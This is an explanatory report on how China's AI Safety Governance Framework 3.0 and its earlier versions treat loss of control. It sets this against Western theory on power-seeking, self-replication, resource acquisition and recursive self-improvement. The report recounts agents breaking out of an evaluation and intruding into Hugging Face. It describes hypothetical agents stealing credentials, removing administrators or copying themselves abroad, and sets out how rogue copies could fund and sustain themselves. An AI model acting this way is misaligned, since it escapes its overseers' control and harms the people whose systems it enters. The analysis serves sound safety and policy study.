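# Loss-of-control risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

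## What the framework is and what loss of control means

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence and how to address them. A new version has come out every September since 2024. Version 3.0 was released on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, Shandong province, at the opening ceremony of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Much of it concerns familiar problems such as false outputs, leaked data and insecure software. A smaller part deals with the possibility that AI systems could escape human control, which Western researchers and laboratories have also warned about.

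### Who wrote it

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published the framework. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, calls it China's key body for cybersecurity standards. Such committees have no legal personality. According to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide for prospective members from the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation, the Standardization Administration of China approves each committee, whose members plan, draft and review the standards for a single field. A national committee has at least 25 members, who come from producers, operators, users, consumers and public-interest groups.

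TC260 formally belongs to the standards system, but it also has ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, states that TC260 organised the work "under the guidance" of the CAC. It names two of the bodies that helped with the drafting, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre, and mentions research institutes and companies without naming them. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*, an older notice from a US trade association, lists a vice chairman of TC260 who was also the CAC's chief engineer and the head of its cybersecurity bureau.

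CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the state broadcaster's public explainer on version 3.0, includes interviews with an official from each of the two named drafting bodies. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's centre said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the academy described an assessment system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

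Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, offers an explanation for this arrangement. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law, and it kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A CAC centre was among the drafters of version 3.0, which fits this explanation. Some press reports say the Chinese government issued the framework, but this is slightly imprecise because a standards committee issued it with guidance from a government regulator.

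### What force it has

The framework is guidance, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law, Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But Wen also called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies when they supervise them. The English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), uses the word "benchmark". Wen added that companies have a commercial reason to follow the recommendations, since users may trust them more if they do.

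If Wen is right, a company that disregards the framework could find its practices harder to defend to an inspector, even where no statute forbids them. But Wen is a scholar, not a regulator, and gave the interview within two days of the release, so this is a forecast of how officials will use the text. Geopolitechs saw the importance of the earlier versions differently, calling version 1.0 a "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules.

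### How it is built

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the Chinese text and an English translation. It opens with five principles. Four are to leave room for innovation while acting quickly against serious harm, to match countermeasures to the level of risk, to combine technical tools with good management, and to cooperate across borders. The fifth, which dates from version 2.0, is "ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control".

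After the principles, TC260 sorts the risks into three classes and sets out technical countermeasures for each. A chapter on governance proposes measures ranging from better top-level design to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under supervision and with some tolerance for error. The framework then gives safety guidelines for four groups: model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who run them, and users. Three appendices cover the grading of risks, the management of AI agents and the basic principles of trustworthy AI. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, for instance to search the web, run programs or change files. The appendix on agents fills nine of the fourteen appendix pages in the Chinese text, and Wen too regards agents as the main new concern of version 3.0.

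TC260 arrives at its three risk classes by looking at AI from three sides. As a piece of technology AI has flaws, and these are the inherent risks: a model invents a court case that never took place, or its training data contain someone's private details. As a tool AI is open to misuse and accident, which gives the application risks, such as a criminal who automates break-ins or a company that grants an agent more access than its task needs. The remaining class, derivative risks, covers the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. At its far end TC260 puts the possible escape of AI from human control. (The English translation has "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. The Chinese word, *yansheng*, is the same in both.)

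The framework classifies risks by source rather than severity, so behaviour that bears on human control appears in every class. A model that deceives its evaluators falls under inherent risks, an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own initiative under application risks, and AI that has escaped human control entirely under derivative risks. The pages on derivative risks therefore leave out much of what TC260 says about control.

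### Losing control and overstepping a task

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives nearly the same definition: humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The UN General Assembly established the panel, a group of 40 experts, in 2025. Because both definitions require control to be reliable, a single act of disobedience or a single successful shutdown is not enough to show whether people still have control.

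The panel was writing about a real case. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People stopped the intrusion, which raises the question of whether it was a loss of control.

Chinese commentators often use a milder word for such cases, *yuejie* (越界), or "overstepping". Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, defines it in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) as a model going beyond its task or authorisation, getting round safety constraints and doing things that nobody permitted. Hu says the 2026 incidents are not enough to show that AI in general is out of control, still less that it has a will of its own. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, similarly said of the Hugging Face case in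 CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) that the agent did not mean to hurt anyone, but that its way of solving the problem was unacceptable.

The practical difference between an overstep and a lasting loss of control is whether people can stop the system once they notice the problem. An engineer can end an overstep by cancelling a password or cutting a network connection, however much damage it has done. Those remedies fail in a lasting loss of control. The system may be hiding what it does, running somewhere the engineer cannot reach, or holding the accounts people would use to shut it down. The amount of harm is a poor guide to which of the two has occurred. Hu counts both fetching published test answers and breaking into a working computer system as oversteps, but stresses that they should worry us very differently.

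Experts disagree about how far such oversteps lead to loss of control. The UN panel's "default interpretation" of the Hugging Face breach is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. If that fully explains the breach, better isolation and stricter permissions will deal with most oversteps. The panel is more worried that current training methods may produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them and hide what they do. In that case, a more capable agent might plan its way around the better isolation too. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, holds that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal its developers did not intend, enough ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it to do so. He sees all three conditions in the breach. The panel as a whole does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will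 stay controllable.

### The four dangers

Some behaviours would make it much harder to recover after an AI system oversteps its limits. One is resource acquisition, in which the system obtains computing power, money, access rights or data that nobody authorised it to have. For example, an agent that has to finish a calculation by the evening might find a colleague's password in a shared file and use it to rent twenty extra servers. It would finish on time, but it would also have computing power that its supervisors do not know about.

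Self-replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself that runs without human help. An agent might copy its own model files to a server abroad and start them there. If its owner switches off the original, the copy keeps running.

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep influence over the surroundings, including the people who oversee the system. For example, an agent that manages a company's user accounts could remove the administrator who can suspend it, because a suspension would interrupt its work. Even an agent without ambition could do this, since staying switched on is useful for almost any task.

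Recursive self-improvement is AI helping build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. For example, a model designs a more efficient training method, engineers use it to train the model's successor, and the successor finds another improvement in half the time. After several rounds, the engineers are approving changes they no longer understand.

All of these behaviours have harmless versions. Businesses let software rent servers automatically, engineers copy models every day, security programs lock users out, and researchers have AI write their training code. The behaviours become a problem when nobody authorised them, or when nobody can check and reverse them. Recursive self-improvement differs from the rest because people normally start it themselves, and they could lose control just because AI improves faster than they can check it, even if no system disobeys an instruction.

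### The two senses of *shikong*

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), from the characters for "lose" and "control", an everyday word that can also describe a skidding car. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang reports that Chinese writing on AI has no settled definition of the term. Li finds two dimensions in its ordinary meaning: a thing fails to run according to the rules or to what people want, and people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Under Li's proposed definition for AI, a system is *shikong* if either it misses the goals that humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

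That "or" makes the term very wide. A delivery robot that drives into a wall satisfies the first half, even though its owner can still retrieve it. Li suggests sorting such cases with a distinction from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's operations as well as paying for or equipping it. "Effective control" concerns particular acts and requires proof that the state ordered them. Similarly, a developer could still have overall control of an AI agent without having had effective control of the one act that went wrong, as would be true of most oversteps.

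Framework 3.0 uses *shikong* in both senses. Under the principle on preventing loss of control, TC260 calls for stronger measures against prominent risks such as *zhinengti xingwei shikong* (agents whose behaviour has gone out of control), with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. In a passage about groups of robots in warehouses, in traffic and on production lines, TC260 warns that the *shikong* of a single machine, meaning its malfunction, could spread through the group. In its introduction to the risk classes, TC260 uses a more exact phrase for the extreme case, *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "to break away from human control".

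Official usage elsewhere is just as broad. In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines for agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, these list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, which suggests a technical fault. Li's glossary also has an entry, taken from Framework 2.0, for the *shikong* of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that entry, information escapes control and terrorists misuse it.

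Journalists switch between the senses of *shikong* without saying so. In *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, an article for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Cao (2026) writes that OpenAI's models went *shikong* during an internal safety test. Cao later discusses AI that creates its own successors, and fears that humans could then lose the power to correct mistakes after the fact. Only the later passage describes a lasting loss of control. Shao Pengming, a security scholar whom Cao interviewed, would rather focus on AI's new level of autonomous action, which safety measures have not caught up with, than on whether AI has "suddenly" gone *shikong*.

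The English phrase "loss of control" also has a range of meanings. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined existing definitions and then proposed a scale with three grades: Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control. In Western debates about advanced AI, however, the phrase usually suggests the severe end of such a scale, while *shikong* need not. A Chinese official who promises to prevent *shikong* may be talking about a warehouse robot, an agent with too many permissions or the survival of humanity, and an English translation will probably use "loss of control" for all three.

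## How Western researchers came to describe the four dangers

Recursive self-improvement is the oldest of the four ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". People still argue over the passage. Salvaggio (2026), who doubts that such an explosion is near, quotes it at the start of the essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

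I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His remark did not explain why a machine might not be docile. The best-known explanation, which appeared about forty years later, applies even to a machine that does not hate people or want freedom.

### Useful means for almost any goal

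The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. In a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to take other people's. Omohundro expected it to break into other machines and copy itself there. He also expected it to try to rewrite its own software, since a better algorithm would help it in every later game.

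The robot shows some version of all four dangers, although nobody gave it a goal beyond chess. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which implies that designers could counteract them. But he doubted that simple barriers would work. If a programmer stopped the robot from changing its own code, it could build a second program to do the forbidden work, or put a new layer of software on top of the protected one.

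Part of the argument depends on a claim about rationality. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles. Omohundro reasoned that a system able to examine itself would remove such flaws and come to maximise a single measure of how desirable each outcome is, which economists call a utility function. Philosophers have doubted this step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts the assumption that agents maximise expected utility, but is sceptical of arguments that sufficiently optimised agents must do so. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had observed that an agent loses little from inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them.

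Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the broader argument the form that later writers usually quote. Under Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except calculating digits of pi. The "instrumental convergence thesis" adds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, which serve only as a means to something else. Bostrom listed survival, preserving one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Similarly, hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly all their other goals.

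On Bostrom's view, self-replication is an easy way for a software agent to survive. He pointed out that software can make exact copies of itself, so an agent might care little whether any particular copy survives, provided that some copy with the same goals carries on.

An agent with a modest goal may still seek more resources. Bostrom imagined one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could acquire more resources to keep checking the count, for as long as doing so didn't require giving up anything it valued. Bostrom also gave several reasons an agent might not seek more intelligence or resources. It may have good expert advice and not need more intelligence of its own, rivals may already hold the resources, or the resources may not be worth the effort of getting them. The argument is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, and today's agents are far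 from that position. But Bostrom's reasoning can also apply to a weak agent when a resource takes very little effort to get, such as a password left in a shared file.

### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom made little use of the word "power". Tarsney notes that later researchers adopted it as an umbrella term because survival, resources, information and intelligence all increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) then expressed the idea mathematically.

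They worked in the standard setting of reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent moves between situations, called states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal agent chooses its actions so as to collect the greatest possible total. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it, taken across many different reward functions. Someone with money can pursue many goals and someone in handcuffs very few, so the first has more power whatever either of them happens to want. The exact definition is:

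POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtracted R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't influence it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

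Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or continue and choose among three other permanent outcomes. Each outcome's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The shutdown outcome is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that continues can take the best of the three others, worth 3/4 on average, so continuing gives it more power.

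Continuing is the best choice for 3/4 of reward functions, because all four outcomes are equally likely to carry the highest reward and three of them require the agent to continue. This holds for any range of rewards, not just 0 to 1, as long as the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution and ties practically never happen. If continuing led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best for 99 per cent of reward functions.

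The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. It applies to any reward function whose numbers are shuffled among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under the theorem's conditions at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the example, four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the other outcomes does in the remaining 18.

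Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown, since it normally closes off every other option. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking takes power from another. This is a large gap for the debate about loss of control, because keeping options open is harmless in itself, as when people save money.

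### Does the theorem apply to trained models?

Real AI systems are not optimal, and their developers do not pick goals at random. A company that trains an assistant rewards it for being helpful and penalises it for causing damage. A count over all possible reward functions might therefore reveal little about the few that training produces.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power, as long as its way of deciding is "retargetable", meaning that someone can direct it to other outcomes by changing its settings. In one example, a Pac-Man player has a ghost on one side and a cherry and an apple on the other. For every setting that sends the player into the ghost, there are two that send it to a piece of fruit. The player could use a crude rule, such as going to the ghost if a number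 from one to six is one and to the fruit otherwise. The result fails for a rule that picks the ghost under every setting. The result matters for commercial AI because companies want agents they can direct to many different tasks, and such agents are retargetable almost by design.

The objection about random goals is harder to answer, and Turner has pressed a version of it against the earlier work. Rewards change a network during training, but the network does not necessarily end up trying to obtain reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accepted that training shapes an agent's goals and asked how much it leaves undetermined. They used the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent pursuing the coin would have behaved the same as one trying to reach the end.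 When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then placed such an agent in a new situation where it could accept or avoid shutdown. The agent had never visited these states in training, so its training had not settled how it should value them. Swapping those values would not change any action it took in training, so the counting argument applies again. If there are n states that the agent could keep returning to after avoiding shutdown, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training would lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the share is again 3/4.

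Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind the proof. The agent must have learned a goal, future rewards must count heavily, and no state from training may be reachable from the new situation. They also assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. This last assumption looks the weakest, since training may well favour some goals, such as simpler ones or ones that resemble what people write about. A developer can also train a model on many varied examples of accepting shutdown, so that the situation is no longer entirely new. The reply therefore shows that good behaviour in training does not by itself rule out power-seeking, but it does not give the probability that a commercial model will resist being switched off.

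*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a broader criticism. Thorstad grants that money would help with many human goals but adds that most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would accept that result in order to get it. The theorem shows much less than this. It shows that an agent will often prefer a position from which it can achieve more, and the agent's goal could be a benign one, such as saving the whales.

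Thorstad also attacks the counting of states by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give developers an easy way to make agents safe. A sensible agent would presumably notice that all of Dreamland amounts to much the same thing, but then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The 3/4 example has the same weakness. If shutdown is split into three outcomes, according to whether it happens on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, only half of reward functions favour continuing.

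Thorstad is less convincing on how much the moral understanding of language models protects us. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will behave halfway through a long task, and in the Hugging Face breach agents crossed boundaries that a chatbot could easily have explained. But nothing in that breach resembled an attempt to rule the world. It was the smaller kind of power-seeking, which Thorstad does not deny.

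Tarsney takes a position between the two camps, finding "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But it is often impossible to tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a large budget and access to a secret database would each let an agent do things the other would not. Prediction becomes easier when absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers. If Tarsney is right, the theory is most informative about systems that researchers have had no opportunity to test.

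Observing and correcting today's models may not resolve the problem either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that the obvious remedy, penalising power-seeking whenever it appears, could favour agents that seek power discreetly or only where nobody is watching, because gaining influence often helps an agent finish its task and earn rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the formal results for the settings in which researchers have proved or measured them, but leaves open whether the most advanced models represent shutdown internally as a cost.

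### When self-improvement speeds up

Current discussion of recursive self-improvement is mostly about companies using AI to do AI research, rather than a robot rewriting its own code. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, treated Good's intelligence explosion as a question about growth from reinvested intelligence. The question is whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

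In a simple model, AI does all the research, and a shortage of computing power does not hold it back. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work the AI does with a fixed amount of computing power.

If r = 1.5, one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, so each doubling needs about 1.59 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers are now twice as efficient, so the doubling takes 1.59 / 2, or about 0.79 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. For r = 0.7 the factor is about 1.35, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

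If the first doubling takes twelve months, the model gives these durations, in months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | about 40 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | about 119 |

For r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than five years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall or another limit must take over. The model is still useful because it separates the question of whether AI takes over all AI research from the question of whether this causes an explosion, which people often confuse. AI could take over all the research without causing an explosion if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, a few quick doublings might be enough to outpace the people who are supposed to check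 the results.

Salvaggio doubts the assumption that AI does all the research. The essay discusses a November 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved about twice as fast as before. Salvaggio objects that such benchmarks consist of tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, while research also requires people to choose questions and abandon bad ideas. In a summer 2026 experiment, AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the human authors graded the results. The agents were good at engineering, but they did not notice when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

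If people remain necessary for that part of the work, their pace limits the whole process and the calculation above does not apply. But one experiment with the agents of mid-2026 cannot show how long people will be needed. AI that automates only the checkable parts of research could still speed it up considerably without starting the feedback loop Good had in mind.

### How a copy could survive on its own

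Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other machines and copies itself, but copying files is the easy part. METR calls the fuller threat model "rogue replication". It involves a series of steps, each of which could fail.

The chain starts when a model is running, or could run, where its developer cannot control it. Thieves might steal the model files, or the developer might release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. An agent with enough access could also send its own files to an outside server. What happens next depends more on whether the model can keep itself running than on which of these occurred.

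The agent needs computing power to do this. A large model does not fit on an ordinary laptop, so the agent must rent specialised servers or break into someone else's. To rent them, it needs accounts that pass a provider's identity checks and money, which it could earn through legitimate online work or steal through fraud. Self-replication depends on resource acquisition at this stage, because an agent that can copy itself but cannot pay its bills will stop within weeks.

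The copies then multiply only if they earn more than they cost to run. If a hundred copies each cost $1,000 a month and earn $1,200, together they have $20,000 left over, enough to run twenty more. At that rate the population grows about ninefold in a year. If each copy earns $900, the hundred can pay for only ninety the next month, and the population eventually dies out even if no one intervenes. A small difference in ability can therefore determine whether the copies are a nuisance or a lasting problem, although real growth would slow as they competed for the same work or the same victims.

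Finally, the copies have to survive after people notice them. Cloud companies can close accounts, banks can freeze payments and police can seize servers. Copies spread across many countries and providers would be harder to remove than a single large cluster, but would also have more trouble coordinating. The population becomes a loss of control in the strict sense only if these countermeasures fail. It could then do serious damage through cybercrime, or gain influence by paying and deceiving people.

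The chain does not depend on a particular motive. A criminal could start it deliberately by telling a stolen model to make money and spread, or an agent with some unrelated goal could start it for Bostrom's reasons. This makes rogue replication somewhat easier to investigate than power-seeking, because testers can check whether a model can rent a server or pass an identity check without first determining the model's goals.

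### From theory to warning signs

Capability thresholds rest on the same idea. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published safety frameworks that use such thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to complete most steps of the replication chain unaided needs better protection against theft before anyone deploys it. The rule would apply even to a perfectly obedient model, so developers don't have to settle the dispute between Thorstad and the power-seeking theorists. However, they must rely on tests that a capable model might recognise and deliberately fail.

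A different approach is to look for behaviour. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". The works they cite for the concept include the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a RAND Corporation report and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so the philosophical argument has had some influence on the policy literature.

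They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (the CoinRun problem) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The four dangers do not match this list exactly.

| Danger | In the earlier theory | In the warning framework of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | A means to almost any goal, according to Omohundro and Bostrom | An indicator of its own, which includes gaining extra permissions and recruiting human helpers |
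| Self-replication | The chess robot copies itself to other machines | No separate indicator; copying model files to outside servers appears among the evidence, next to attempts to preserve goals |
| Power-seeking | The preference for states with more options, in Turner and colleagues' theorem | No separate indicator; elements appear under scheming, manipulation and self-preserving behaviour |
| Recursive self-improvement | Good's intelligence explosion | A future concern under behavioural drift |

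The framework keeps only resource acquisition under its own name. It divides power-seeking into acts that an investigator could observe, such as lying to an operator or hiding an error, which is sensible for a monitoring scheme. Placing self-improvement under drift is odder, because drift suggests a slow loss of good behaviour after release, while the danger in Good's argument is how quickly a system could improve itself.

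Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also set out warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or several indicators in a single case. At Level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The Hugging Face breach, which happened some months after they published the scale, shows how hard the scale is to apply. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into a real company's systems.

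In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy might have to evaluate the risk of loss of control. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that subverts oversight or shutdown, behaves contrary to human instruction, or operates beyond its intended scope. This is much broader than the think tank's own definition because it applies even if people could still put things right. It is close to the wide meaning that Li Qiang proposed for *shikong*.

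## The first two versions, 2024 and 2025

Three of the four dangers appear together in a single sentence of version 1.0, which TC260 released on 9 September 2024. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. It does not mention the fourth danger, recursive self-improvement. In version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 kept the sentence but changed its beginning, moved it to another class of risk and surrounded it with measures for keeping AI under human control.

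### The sentence in both versions

TC260 supplied its own English text of version 1.0. For version 2.0, the table uses the English wording that Jiang quoted in China Daily.

| Part of the sentence | Version 1.0, in TC260's English | Version 2.0, as quoted by Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "the fast development of AI technologies" | "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" |
| Certainty | "there is a risk" | "it cannot be excluded" |
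| Resources | "autonomously acquiring external resources" | the same words |
| Copying | "conducting self-replication" | "self-replicating" |
| Self-awareness | "become self-aware" | "developing self-awareness" |
| Power | "seeking for external power" | "seeking external power" |
| Outcome | "attempting to seize control from humans" | "vying with humanity for control" |

The differences in certainty and outcome between the English texts come from translation. The Chinese text of version 1.0 already contains the phrase *bu paichu* (不排除), "it cannot be ruled out", and already describes AI contending with humans for control. The Straits Times reports both points in its account of version 1.0. The Chinese wording therefore does not support the conclusion, which the English texts might suggest, that TC260 had become less sure of the danger by 2025 or had given the machine a milder aim. The "power"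 in "external power" translates *quanli* (权力), which means authority, not electricity.

TC260 kept self-awareness in version 2.0. The Straits Times leaves it out of its summary of that version, but Jiang's quotation includes it and Geopolitechs lists it among the risks. Including it in a safety document is awkward because there is no accepted test for it. The danger does not depend on it either, since Omohundro's chess robot did not need to be conscious to be dangerous. TC260 lists self-awareness alongside the other developments without claiming that they require it, but a hurried reader could easily think the passage is about machines becoming conscious and dismiss it as science fiction.

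The sentence gives little detail for a threat model in both versions. TC260 lists what an AI system might do, but does not explain why it would do it or which safeguards would have to fail first. A hospital could not use the sentence to check whether its scheduling agent posed this kind of risk.

### One countermeasure in version 1.0

Version 1.0 had only two classes of risk, inherent and application. Geopolitechs mistakenly includes a third, derivative risks. TC260's text divides the risks between the technology and its use, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the third class to version 2.0. In 2024 TC260 therefore put the loss-of-control passage among the application risks, in a group called "ethical risks". It came last in the catalogue, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work,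 education and having children.

A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". TC260 assigned the same measure to the disruption of the traditional social order. A power company could comply by making sure its engineers can run the grid by hand if the AI fails. This would help in a breakdown but do little about an AI system that had already copied itself to servers elsewhere, which is part of the danger TC260 described.

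TC260 was more specific about weapons. It told developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from their training sets, and it called for better tracing of how AI systems are ultimately used. It proposed no comparable measures for resource acquisition or self-replication, such as testing whether a model is capable of either.

Other parts of version 1.0 bear on human control without mentioning the scenario. TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", which it did not specify. It wanted developers to be able to return commercial products to an earlier version. It also wanted users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and control, and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. These measures all make sense for ordinary failures,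 and TC260 also used the phrase "loss of control" for an ordinary failure, listing it with degraded performance and interruptions as something that improper use or an outside attack might cause.

### The "leap" in intelligence

Version 1.0 attributed loss-of-control risk to the general progress of the technology. In version 2.0, TC260 described a specific scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power.

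This affects how much warning people would get. If abilities grow steadily, a developer might see a model fail to rent a server one year and half succeed the next, and could add safeguards in between. A leap could remove that interval. It would also be a problem for TC260's principle of "agile governance", which relies on following technical trends and adjusting the measures as they change, because a yearly update might come too late.

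TC260 does not explain what would cause a leap. Recursive self-improvement might, but so might a new training method invented by people, so calling the passage a warning about self-improvement would go too far. Chinese experts were discussing that idea at the time. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the July 2025 World AI Conference, reports that Zheng Nanning warned there of a loss of control through recursive self-improvement. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, on AI that April. Version 2.0 came out only a few months later, but the timing does not show that Zheng's warning influenced the drafters.

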